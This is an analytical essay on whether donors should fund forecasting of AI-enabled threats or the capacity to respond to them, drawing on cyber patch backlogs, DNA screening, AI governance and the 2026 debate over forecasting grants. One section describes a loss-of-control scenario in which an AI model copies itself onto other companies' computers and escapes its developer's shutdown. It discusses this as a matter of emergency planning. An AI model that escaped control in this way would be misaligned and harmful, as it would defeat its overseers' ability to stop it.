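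The headline figures are based on an assumption that government prevention works in 5% of cases. Mueller and colleagues also tried 2% and 10%, and offer some evidence that effects of about this size are possible. After governments unexpectedly improved their budget balance by at least 1.5% of GDP, deaths from conflict fell by about 9%. This is useful but indirect support, because a healthier budget is not a prevention programme. Much of the return also comes from protecting economic growth. With growth left out and the most pessimistic assumptions about costs and success, prevention paid for itself in only four of the 12 stages.

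The ratios also depend on knowing where to act. In an invented example, five of 50 countries are heading for wars that would each cost $20 billion. A prevention programme costs $100 million per country and averts 5% of the loss, or $1 billion, wherever a war is coming.

| Where the funder acts | Spent | Loss averted | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five countries heading for war | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $10 |
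| Twenty countries that a forecast picks out, including four of the five | $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 |
| All 50 countries | $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 |

The programme is equally effective in every row, and only the targeting changes. The IMF simulation allows for false alarms, but it assumes that governments can choose targets with monthly forecasts and start work within a quarter. The famine in Somalia suggests that starting that quickly is optimistic. *If You Only Have a Hammer* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the underlying model, finds that the benefits of prevention depend critically on using forecasts systematically. A return of $75 is therefore a return on forecasting and response together.

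Targeting is also weakest in peaceful countries, where prevention sounds most attractive. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* explains that first outbreaks are hard to predict there because so few peaceful countries go to war. In the paper's model, being able to calm a conflict after it starts reduces a government's incentive to prevent one, so some kinds of response capacity may make governments less willing to act early.

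### How far this applies to AI threats

Weather forecasts were worth the investment where people could act cheaply, had frequent chances to use a forecast, and had seen enough forecasts to know how far to trust them. Some AI-enabled threats meet these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | AI-assisted fraud and ransomware | AI-enabled epidemic or loss of control over an AI system |
|---|---|---|
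| Users can act cheaply | Often. Hospitals can patch software, and a clerk can phone a supplier before paying a suspicious invoice | Sometimes. Plans and drills are cheap, but halting a widely used AI system is not |
| Events are frequent | Yes | No |
| Repetition builds trust | It can | Hardly at all, except through forecasts of nearer events such as test results |

The comparison with storms is imperfect even for fraud and ransomware, because criminals, unlike hurricanes, adapt to preparations. If they find one flaw patched, they will look for another. Some of the loss that a good forecast averts will reappear elsewhere, and the forecast may look wrong because people acted on it. AI also changes faster than the weather does, so a forecaster's record from two years ago may be a poor guide to how well they understand the newest models.

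A county can also learn from hurricane forecasts roughly when the wind will arrive and how strong it will be, which is enough to decide whether to pay for overtime. If cyberattack forecasts were as specific, a hospital network could use the cost-loss rule to decide, for example, which nights to staff.

Forecasts of AI catastrophes are far more uncertain than forecasts of tomorrow's wind. In Molina and Rudik's formula, greater uncertainty makes each improvement in a forecast more valuable. But the formula assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve and that users know how large those errors tend to be, and these assumptions are poorly suited to a threat that has never occurred.

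The evidence on response also has limits when applied to AI. Bangladesh could build shelters with confidence because cyclones hit the same coast every few years, and a shelter built for one can be used in the next. People preparing for an AI catastrophe don't know what form it will take and could prepare for the wrong one, much as Britain planned for pandemic influenza and then faced a coronavirus.

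## Is response the bottleneck for AI threats now?

Preparing for the wrong threat is a small worry in computer security, because defenders already have long lists of specific flaws and struggle to fix them all.

### Software flaws

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos models had an unprecedented ability to find flaws in software. It gave about 50 organisations early access so they could repair important programs before attackers had similar tools. Within weeks, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finding flaws used to be the slow part of software security, but by May the slow part was checking, reporting and fixing them.

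On 22 June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected the most advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, reported for CNN that such models could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses. The agencies made the more limited claim that breaches would occur and that preparation would help to contain them.

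The statement is a poor forecast because it gives no probability and nobody can check whether a model has exceeded expectations. But a better forecast would hardly have changed the advice. The agencies told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace software that no longer gets updates, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a break-in. They said these steps were not new but were now urgent. Most of the steps resemble the hospital network's cheap protection, which was worth buying at any plausible probability of attack.

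The clearest figures on response come from Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the numbers of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
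| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 150 reports and patched about 23 flaws a week. In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. That window no longer explains the gap, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, three-fifths of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The true number of patches may be somewhat higher, since maintainers don't always announce them.

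The shortage of people begins before a report reaches the maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94% of them genuine, but only 1,862 of those had been sent to maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings directly, without outside review, which left more of the checking to the maintainers. Several maintainers had already told Anthropic in May that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly, so another thousand findings would lengthen their queue without protecting anyone.

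Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations employ people to fix flaws, so the contrast resembles the one between existing and new letters in the American cities. However, their flaws may also have been easier to fix.

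A funder can buy some of the missing capacity. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. This saved the maintainers a lot of reading, but they still had to fix the flaws.

Critics doubt that the backlog is as dangerous as it looks. The security expert Bruce Schneier observed in June that almost none of the flaws had patches, but in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he also found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. The developers of curl, a widely used program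 for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and rated six as minor.

Two in 442 probably understates the danger, because it covers only published flaws, and attackers may not yet know about the others. Still, it suggests that accurate forecasts are valuable even here. If attackers will use fewer than one flaw in a hundred, and volunteers can fix only a small share of them, a forecast of which flaws attackers will use would help the volunteers a lot.

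### The cost of patching quickly

On 17 November 2026, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network for classified messages began to fail. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. The NSA's head of cyber security had signed the Five Eyes advice to patch faster five months earlier.

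*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP. But *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) said it was unknown at the time whether AI or people had found the flaw behind the NSA's repairs.

The NSA's trouble came in the same week as several other large computer outages. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, and JPMorgan Chase and Apple had problems soon afterwards. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft blamed its failure partly on a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer,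 but did not explain what the fix was for. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, Whittaker (2026) blames decades of underinvestment and postponed maintenance.

Of these outages, only the NSA's has a public explanation that involves security patches, so together they are weak evidence about AI. They are better evidence that responding to threats can disrupt operations, even at an agency full of experts. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials, who think that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if people are careless.

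Waiting to install patches has become riskier too. Google reported in November that attackers use AI to take patches apart, work out which flaws they repair and exploit those flaws.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital network can install a patch at once or test it for five days first. An attack through the flaw would cost $10 million. Testing cuts the chance of a $5 million outage from 15% to 3%, which saves an expected $600,000. If attackers have a 1% chance of getting in on each day of delay, five days of testing add about $500,000 in expected losses, so the network should test first. At 2% a day, the delay adds about $1 million, so it should patch at once. A forecast of how soon attackers will strike can change the decision. But if the network paid for a laboratory that could finish the tests in one day, it should test first at either rate and would no longer need the forecast.

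### Dangerous DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus could do the same. A supplier can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. An advisory board to the US government recommended standards for screening in 2006, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Many large suppliers already screen. The remaining danger comes mainly from suppliers that don't, since a criminal needs only one of them.

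In 2024, the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain had meanwhile issued voluntary guidance. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen, which cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member governments agree to it. At the end of 2025, 19 years after the American recommendation, neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union had a law in force requiring every supplier to screen.

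Successive governments endorsed screening, so doubt about the threat does not explain this delay well. The biorisk study's experts also expected compulsory screening, combined with other safeguards, to cut the risk sharply. Legislators still have to decide to require it, and a more exact probability of an epidemic would add little. A funder could instead pay people to draft the law and argue for it, or pay for free screening software that lowers the cost of compliance for small suppliers.

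### An AI system out of control

Governments have some power over AI models that their developers still control. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to both, only days after releasing Fable 5 to the public. A willing government can evidently get a leading company to withdraw a model quickly.

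A model that had copied itself onto other companies' computers would be much harder to stop, because its developer could no longer switch it off and officials might not know which law let them shut it down. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the leading companies' published safety policies with clear internal triggers. If a model reaches a set level of ability in tests, the company must add safeguards or hold back its release, and a named group decides.

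Mengesha found no explicit plan in these policies for several awkward cases, including a model that escapes but fails to make itself more capable. Each policy also covers only one company. In a crisis, AI companies, cloud providers and officials might be discussing their response for the first time, or acting without knowing what the others intend.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, recommended that governments fill similar gaps by deciding in advance when emergency powers would apply, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, and investing in the technical means of shutting models down. Although China's national emergency plan covers AI security incidents, an official who received an excellent forecast of loss of control in 2026 would often have had no procedure to follow.

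### Why governments have not agreed

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international AI governance has failed because the politics and economics of AI make binding agreement close to impossible, and "not due to a lack of foresight." They give four reasons, and a better forecast would help with at most one or two of them.

| Barrier, according to Wilkinson and colleagues | Would a better forecast help? |
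|---|---|
| The United States and China each want to win, and China cannot accept outside inspection of its models | Perhaps a little, if it convinced both that winning was dangerous |
| International bodies cannot enforce rules and often need everyone's consent | No |
| Companies have far more money, staff and information than regulators | No |
| Countries and experts no longer agree on facts or on whom to trust | Possibly, if all sides trusted the forecaster |

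On the last barrier, Wilkinson and colleagues come close to making the credibility reply. They write that international agreements cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk, and that governing AI requires trusted ways to make those assessments. But they are describing a lack of trust, which greater accuracy would not necessarily fix.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction untenable. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks, although experts had understood both dangers for years. These examples can't show how often foresight works by itself, because when an agreement prevents a disaster, there is no disaster to study. They concede that crises do not reliably produce good rules.

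Their diagnosis doesn't mean that the next dollar should go to the biggest barrier. No charitable grant will end the rivalry between the United States and China, however much it holds back a response. The best use of a grant may be more modest, such as preparing a draft treaty that diplomats could use after a crisis, or arranging regular contact between technical experts in rival countries.

### Who pays for response

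Mengesha argues that response is underfunded because a few pay for benefits that are spread across many. Suppose a company keeps an emergency team on standby. The team costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which $4 million would have fallen on the company. Society gains $40 million overall, but the company loses $6 million, so it won't hire the team unless someone requires or pays it to.

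Companies have further reasons not to commit in advance to a response. Publishing a commitment to act when a certain danger appears weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and rivals. If they set the threshold for acting too low, false alarms will create pressure to raise it. Someone also has to keep the warning indicators up to date.

But public forecasts have the same problem, so companies will underfund them too. Mengesha's argument explains why governments and charities should pay for response, but it doesn't show that they should spend the next dollar on response rather than forecasting. Mengesha also doesn't want to cut prevention, and still ranks it first for threats to humanity's survival.

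A charity can commission a forecast without anyone's permission, but many responses depend on the companies that bear the cost. Mengesha proposes a public register to reduce this difficulty. An authority would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each, what would trigger their response and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check these plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might also have to put up money that it would lose if it failed to act as promised. Nobody would have to agree on how likely each crisis was.

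One piece of evidence in the paper favours better information. In experiments based on climate negotiations, players pay into a shared fund to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapse when players are unsure how much is needed or how bad the catastrophe would be, even if they understand the stakes and want to cooperate. A forecaster who could show where serious danger begins might therefore help AI companies cooperate. Nobody can yet locate that point for AI, so Mengesha would start by letting each party see what the others intend to do.

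### What London and Washington can do

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023 with £100 million over two years. Wilkinson and colleagues call this significant but less than the big AI laboratories spend in a week. The money did give Britain an ability to detect danger. In 2026, the institute found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. But regulators in general still depend on companies to grant access to their models voluntarily, and they cannot compel full disclosure. The British government promised an AI law, then concentrated on attracting American investment. For now, Britain lacks regulatory powers, and the will to create them, more than it lacks knowledge of what the models can do.

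In the United States, an acting director signed the Five Eyes statement for CISA, the agency that leads civilian cyber defence. The president nominated the security chief of the software company Palantir to lead the agency only in November. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an October commentary, calls for the government to rebuild its expertise. Yet the government can act fast where it has authority and an established routine. In October, CISA gave federal agencies days to patch the most serious PHP flaws. But when a dangerous flaw in Java, another common programming language, became known in November, CISA could only urge companies to install the update.

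The president's position also shifted that autumn. On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). By early November he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

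This is a poor test of what creates political will. Too much happened in those weeks, including the midterm campaign, to credit any one cause, and a task force commits the government to very little. The order against Anthropic's models is more revealing, because the same administration issued it three months before the president spoke of a hoax. Anthropic had already demonstrated that its models were skilled at hacking, and the administration acted firmly on that threat to national security. The president dismissed a catastrophe for which there was no such demonstration. This suggests evidence of what a model can do now may move this government more than a probability for 2050 would.

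### Inaction and doubt

The word "hoax" also expresses disbelief, and people who disbelieve a warning may not act on it even if they have the staff and powers to do so. Sometimes the doubt is reasonable. The developers of curl, for example, had rejected more than half of earlier reports, so they had good reason to be wary of new ones.

Checking whether people who accept a threat act on it is one way to distinguish doubt from inability to respond. Many software maintainers accept that the flaws in their software are real but ask for more time, so they lack capacity. Governments have endorsed DNA screening for years without requiring it, which suggests a lack of will.

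Loss of control is different because many officials and experts do not accept that it is a serious threat. An official who puts the chance at one in a thousand may reasonably reject a measure that seems overdue to a colleague who puts it at one in ten. A forecast they both trusted might settle their disagreement, while more money for emergency staff would not. But forecasters have no track record on this threat that could earn that trust.

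## What has money spent on forecasting changed so far?

Donors have spent tens of millions of dollars trying to build forecasts that people can trust, and in spring 2026 effective altruists argued publicly about whether the spending had changed anything. Coefficient Giving ended its Forecasting Fund on 30 March. About four weeks later, Marcus Abramovitch published *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, which drew replies from several people whose work it criticised.

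### The case for stopping

Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, still ranked eighth two years after quitting, and has made tens of thousands of dollars on the betting site Polymarket. Someone with that record would gain status if forecasting proved useful, so the criticism goes against Abramovitch's own interest.

Abramovitch estimates that donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and argues that they should have seen results by now. The total is rough. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded appropriately* (2026), puts Coefficient Giving's share at about $50 million over close to a decade. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, said it had never received the millions that Abramovitch's post attributed to it, and Abramovitch accepted the correction. The post also credits the Forecasting Research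 Institute (FRI) with tens of millions. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists $6.3 million for FRI, and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) lists another $10.1 million. Together these come to $16.4 million, though they may not be all of FRI's grants.

Abramovitch also thinks forecasters, like promoters of blockchain, have a tool and are looking for a problem to use it on. A donor should start with a problem and then choose the tool. One commenter answered that seatbelts and childproof medicine caps were useful long before most people adopted them. Abramovitch replied that very useful products, such as chatbots, spread quickly with little marketing. Products that please their buyers do, but safety measures often spread slowly, as DNA screening has, so slow adoption is weak evidence that forecasts are useless.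 The complaint about starting with the tool is stronger, because the EU's security institute saw the same mistake in conflict warning.

Abramovitch can point to hardly any case in which a forecast demonstrably improved a decision, and contrasts this with about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and AI laws that have passed or nearly passed. Abramovitch concludes that donors who accept many failures in the hope of a rare, enormous success must also stop funding bets that haven't paid off, and that forecasting survives because effective altruists enjoy it. Enjoyment may explain some of the funding, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts help anyone.

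### The institute's reply

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and co-founder, replied at length under the post and disclosed his interest. Abramovitch answered that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. Rosenberg's interest gives readers good reason to check his evidence, but he can't publish much of it.

He reports that FRI has informed AI companies' decisions about their published safety policies, known as scaling policies, advised senior American national security officials, and informed research at American and British agencies. The public evidence mostly shows that people read FRI's work. The International AI Safety Report and several newspapers cite it, and FRI has given presentations to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office. Citations don't show that an official made a different decision because of a forecast.

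Rosenberg argues that donors should compare FRI with think tanks and with organisations that publish data for everyone, since their benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. This is fair, but it doesn't show that FRI is good value. He admits that most attempts to evaluate think tanks have disappointed him too. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all his examples concern AI, so FRI should be compared with every other use of AI safety money, which is a much harder test. Rosenberg broadly agreed with that comparison.

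He also concedes that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that FRI had not yet worked out whom to trust instead. He says forecasts of a policy's effects still don't fit decision-makers' needs well. He thinks numbers work best alongside detailed research on the same topic, which often doesn't exist. Forecasting's impact so far is "far from the dream" he has long had for it, and he is unsure whether it will be large enough in future. These admissions deserve more weight than his claims of influence, because he had no incentive to make them.

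### What confidential influence can prove

Secrecy makes the lack of public successes weaker evidence against forecasting grants. Suppose a donor starts out 30% confident that the grants produce large benefits, and expects that, if they do, there was a 60% chance of a clear public success by now. After seeing none, the donor should lower the 30% to about 15%. If most successes would stay confidential, so that the public had only a 20% chance of seeing one, the donor should lower it only to about 26%.

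But secrecy can't raise the estimate above 30%, because an institute with little influence could also say its best work was confidential. FRI's funders know more than outsiders, because Rosenberg has shown them the cases. Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated forecasting fund but still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds. That would make sense if it found some of the work valuable and much of it not, though it may just have reorganised.

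Forecasting also adds nothing to a decision that would have been the same without it. One commenter argued that AI companies' scaling policies are weak, that companies ignore them when profits are at stake, and that they would probably have behaved the same way without FRI. Another suspected that FRI had made the policies worse because, in that commenter's view, the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had greatly underestimated the chance of human extinction from AI. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies concerned biological and cyber threats, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. That agreement is limited reassurance, because both groups in the biorisk study predicted that AI would match top virologists years later than it did.

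FRI could provide better evidence without revealing secrets by asking each company or agency to write down its plans both before and after seeing a forecast. An independent reviewer could then publish how many plans changed and in which direction. The direction matters because helping AI companies might do more harm than good, as one commenter suspected.

### Decisions people have described in public

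Rosenberg's best public example is a funding decision. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for harder tests of AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. It closed the call after making $25 million in grants. The announcement cites FRI's tournament, in which people who disagreed about the risk of catastrophe broadly agreed on how fast AI would improve on existing tests. Better scores on those tests would therefore not settle the disagreement, so the funder asked for tests that might change a sceptic's mind.

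The forecasts were useful because all the participants had answered the same questions, which showed where they disagreed. Accuracy had little to do with it, since the participants greatly underestimated how soon AI would do well on those tests. The example is also rather circular, because a funder of forecasting used a forecasting study to decide to fund more measurement, and it doesn't show that anyone acted on a threat.

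The size of the benefit also depends on what would have happened otherwise:

value of influence = money affected × rise in the chance of the decision × gain over the next-best use

If the tournament raised the chance of the call by 20 percentage points, and the new tests were worth 50% more than what the funder would otherwise have paid for, the tournament's contribution would be $25 million × 0.2 × 0.5, or $2.5 million. That would be a respectable return for one study, but only a tenth of the full $25 million.

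A commenter on Abramovitch's LessWrong post described a smaller but clearer case. They had used prediction markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue, and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. They also built a website that would text users if the markets' probability of a nuclear launch passed 90%. This applies the cost-loss rule, with the action and the threshold chosen in advance. Abramovitch found the example interesting but was not persuaded.

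Another commenter pointed out that winnings in such markets are worthless if civilisation collapses. If traders see a one-in-four chance that a nuclear attack would make money useless, a true risk of 10% will appear in the market as just under 8%. Anyone using these prices to decide when to act against a catastrophe would therefore need to set the threshold for acting a little lower.

Researchers have found a more routine use for forecasts in planning experiments. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works unpaid on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, says she would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts to help decide how many participants it needs. In her team's data, averaging several people's forecasts removed about 60% of the squared error, and further adjustments removed about 60% of what remained. Averaging as few as five forecasts achieved much of the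 first reduction. Research on methods has evidently made these forecasts more accurate, and researchers can use that accuracy immediately.

In other cases, people disagree about whether the forecast improved the decision. One commenter thought that research on how hard it is to grow meat from cells had led donors to spend millions of dollars better, for instance on campaigns against cages. Another doubted that it had moved donors in the right direction. A forecast can change a decision for the worse, so donors need to check how the decision turned out as well as whether the forecast influenced it.

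Vivalt also suggested estimating the combined effect of cases that nobody can publish. She and others in the field know of organisations that are interested in forecasts and together spend over $100 billion a year, though she expects most of them to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. If forecasts informed 0.1% of that spending and made it 5% more effective, they would be worth $5 million a year, or $50 million if they informed 1%. Abramovitch distrusts sums that multiply a tiny percentage by a huge number. Vivalt replied that the percentage here is a share of a budget, which an organisation can trace by recording which of its programmes use forecasts. She is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would be much better evidence than anything either side has offered.

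### Numbers, reasons and habits

Some of the dispute arises because "forecasting" refers to several kinds of work. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed that the record of tournament forecasting "isn't great", though he expects it to become more useful as AI advances and important questions become easier to state precisely. He was more enthusiastic about long, detailed studies that give people new ways of thinking about a problem. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* likewise argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often more useful than their final numbers. That piece was partly promoting a forecasting system that displays its reasoning, but Rosenberg's call for detailed research to accompany FRI's panels supports a similar view.

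An employee of Founders Pledge, which also funds forecasting, doubted that more precise probabilities are worth buying. The employee argued that no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one. Founders Pledge had recently paid to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone the employee interviewed about that grant saw the forecasts as a by-product and valued the process, which made people ask useful questions, bring disagreements into the open and break their reasoning into steps.

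If they are right, part of the forecasting budget has also paid for responsiveness, since an organisation that argues well about its forecasts should find it easier to act on them, though the interviews don't show that it does. Sempere (2026), a forecaster whose newsletter lost its grant, writes in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation* that prediction markets struggle to connect with real decisions and may turn into casinos as a result. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* also describes judgmental forecasting as cut off from most decision-making. Another commenter on Abramovitch's post blamed funders for preferring platforms and tournaments, which produce neat results, over the harder job of getting leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will change what they do.

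### Where the money goes

Forecasting receives a small share of donors' spending on AI threats. The table combines a commenter's figure for the Forecasting Fund, figures from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and an estimate from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder and purpose | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Forecasting Fund | – | $15.9 million | Closed in March |
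| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, security and training of new researchers | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | – | $0 | $250 million expected |

In 2025 the Forecasting Fund gave away less than a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety. One commenter put AI-related forecasting grants from all donors at perhaps $10 million a year, even counting *AI 2027* and the testing organisation METR. Abramovitch thought $25 million was closer, because other funds also make forecasting grants. Both estimates are small compared with the roughly $550 million that the funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave in 2025, or the $1.8 billion the Bulletin projects for 2026, though the Bulletin's totals count some money twice.

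Some of the rest of that money pays for prevention rather than response. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for research on making AI systems behave as intended, which is prevention. The biosecurity and resilience budgets are closer to response but also include prevention. None of these funders publishes a total for emergency plans, patching teams or the people who would shut down a runaway model, so their accounts don't directly show how spending on forecasting compares with spending on response.

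The definition of forecasting matters just as much. In 2026, Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. That is almost $23 million a year, more than the Forecasting Fund gave in 2025, so the funder evidently still wants to measure AI progress and anticipate what comes next.

FRI seems to receive less money than the organisations Rosenberg compares it with. Its 2025 grants come to about $3.4 million a year. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million over two years for that think tank, or nearly $5.8 million a year. These figures don't measure what each organisation achieved per dollar.

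### Past results and the next grant

Abramovitch's case is mostly about the average return, which is the total value forecasting has produced divided by the total donors have spent on it. A donor deciding on a new grant needs the marginal return, which is the value the next dollar would add. In one commenter's hypothetical example, $100 million of spending has produced only $10 million of value, but another $10 million would raise the total to $30 million. The new grant would return $2 for every dollar, even though the programme as a whole would still have lost money.

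*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded appropriately* holds that the money that launched Metaculus and Manifold has had an incredible return, because tens of thousands of people use the sites every day. It compares them to Wikipedia, which did far more good than a team of paid encyclopedia writers would have done. Although it disagrees completely with Abramovitch about past spending, it agrees that tens of millions of dollars more for forecasting in general would probably return little.

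Past results are still evidence about future ones. If a donor has paid for ten forecasting projects and no institution has acted on any of them, an eleventh of the same kind is unlikely to do better. A project deserves a separate estimate if it differs in whatever kept institutions from acting on the earlier ones, for example because an agency has already agreed what it will do at each forecast probability.

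The commercial prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi have each raised billions of dollars, so charities now have little reason to subsidise betting on elections. But these markets are bad at forecasting distant threats. A bet that pays out in nine years ties up money that could have grown by 55% at 5% interest, so few traders will bother to correct a slightly wrong price. Rosenberg adds that markets give poor incentives for forecasting unlikely events and aren't well suited to estimating how much a policy would change a risk. An extra dollar from a charity is more likely to be useful if it pays specialists to answer these questions directly than if it funds another platform.

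### Charitable money and public money

A charitable dollar can also make more difference in forecasting because the budgets are so small. Another $1.6 million would have increased the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants by a tenth. The same sum would add little to an emergency budget, since Miami-Dade County alone received more than eight times as much before Hurricane Irma.

Responding to AI threats also requires powers that donors cannot buy. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call to found new AI safety organisations, notes that aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, while finance has auditors and deposit insurance. Until recently AI had nothing similar. A charity can design such a body, train its staff and run a trial version, but only a government can give it the right to inspect a company or order a cloud provider to switch off its machines.

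A field's small budget is not enough reason to fund it, since the field may be small because it has little to offer. Donors also seldom have to choose between a forecast and the response itself, because they can fund the lawyers, organisers and technical experts who persuade governments to respond. This work can cost as little as forecasting. Suppose a $1 million campaign raises by two percentage points the chance that a government spends $200 million on preparations that avert $600 million of harm. The preparations have a net benefit of $400 million, so the campaign is worth $8 million on average. A $1 million forecast aimed at the same government would have to raise that chance by more than two points to be the better use of the money. The campaign's effect would be as hard to verify as FRI's influence, so Abramovitch's distrust of small percentages applies equally to both.

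Governments also buy forecasts, as the United States did for hurricanes, and on a scale that charities can't match. A donor could fund an AI threat forecast for its first few years while an agency sees whether it changes any decisions. If it does, the agency could take over the funding. This trial would also produce the public record of results that Abramovitch found missing.

Money may soon stop being the main constraint. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* anticipates a great deal of new philanthropic money and lists forecasting among the supporting fields the fund will pay for. Coefficient Giving says it is already limited mainly by staff time. If money is plentiful, a forecasting grant takes little of it away from response, but the grant still takes up a grantmaker's time and may employ someone who could otherwise write a government's emergency plan.

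## Can better forecasts create the will to act?

Most people who have publicly credited a forecast with changing a decision, such as when to evacuate a venue or which AI tests to fund, were already willing to act. According to the credibility reply, better forecasts can also make unwilling people willing. This could happen in three ways. Shared estimates could settle a factual disagreement that stops a group from acting together (consensus). A public record of accuracy could make people more likely to listen to the forecaster's next warning (credibility). And a forecast that everyone sees could show each company or government that the others also recognise the threat (common knowledge).

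Any of these problems could stall a hospital network's board. Its directors may disagree about the risk, distrust the adviser who estimated it, or fear that rival networks will carry on as normal while theirs cancels appointments.

### Measurement and argument

The best evidence that shared estimates can bring people together comes from a laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, while the others had only the internet.

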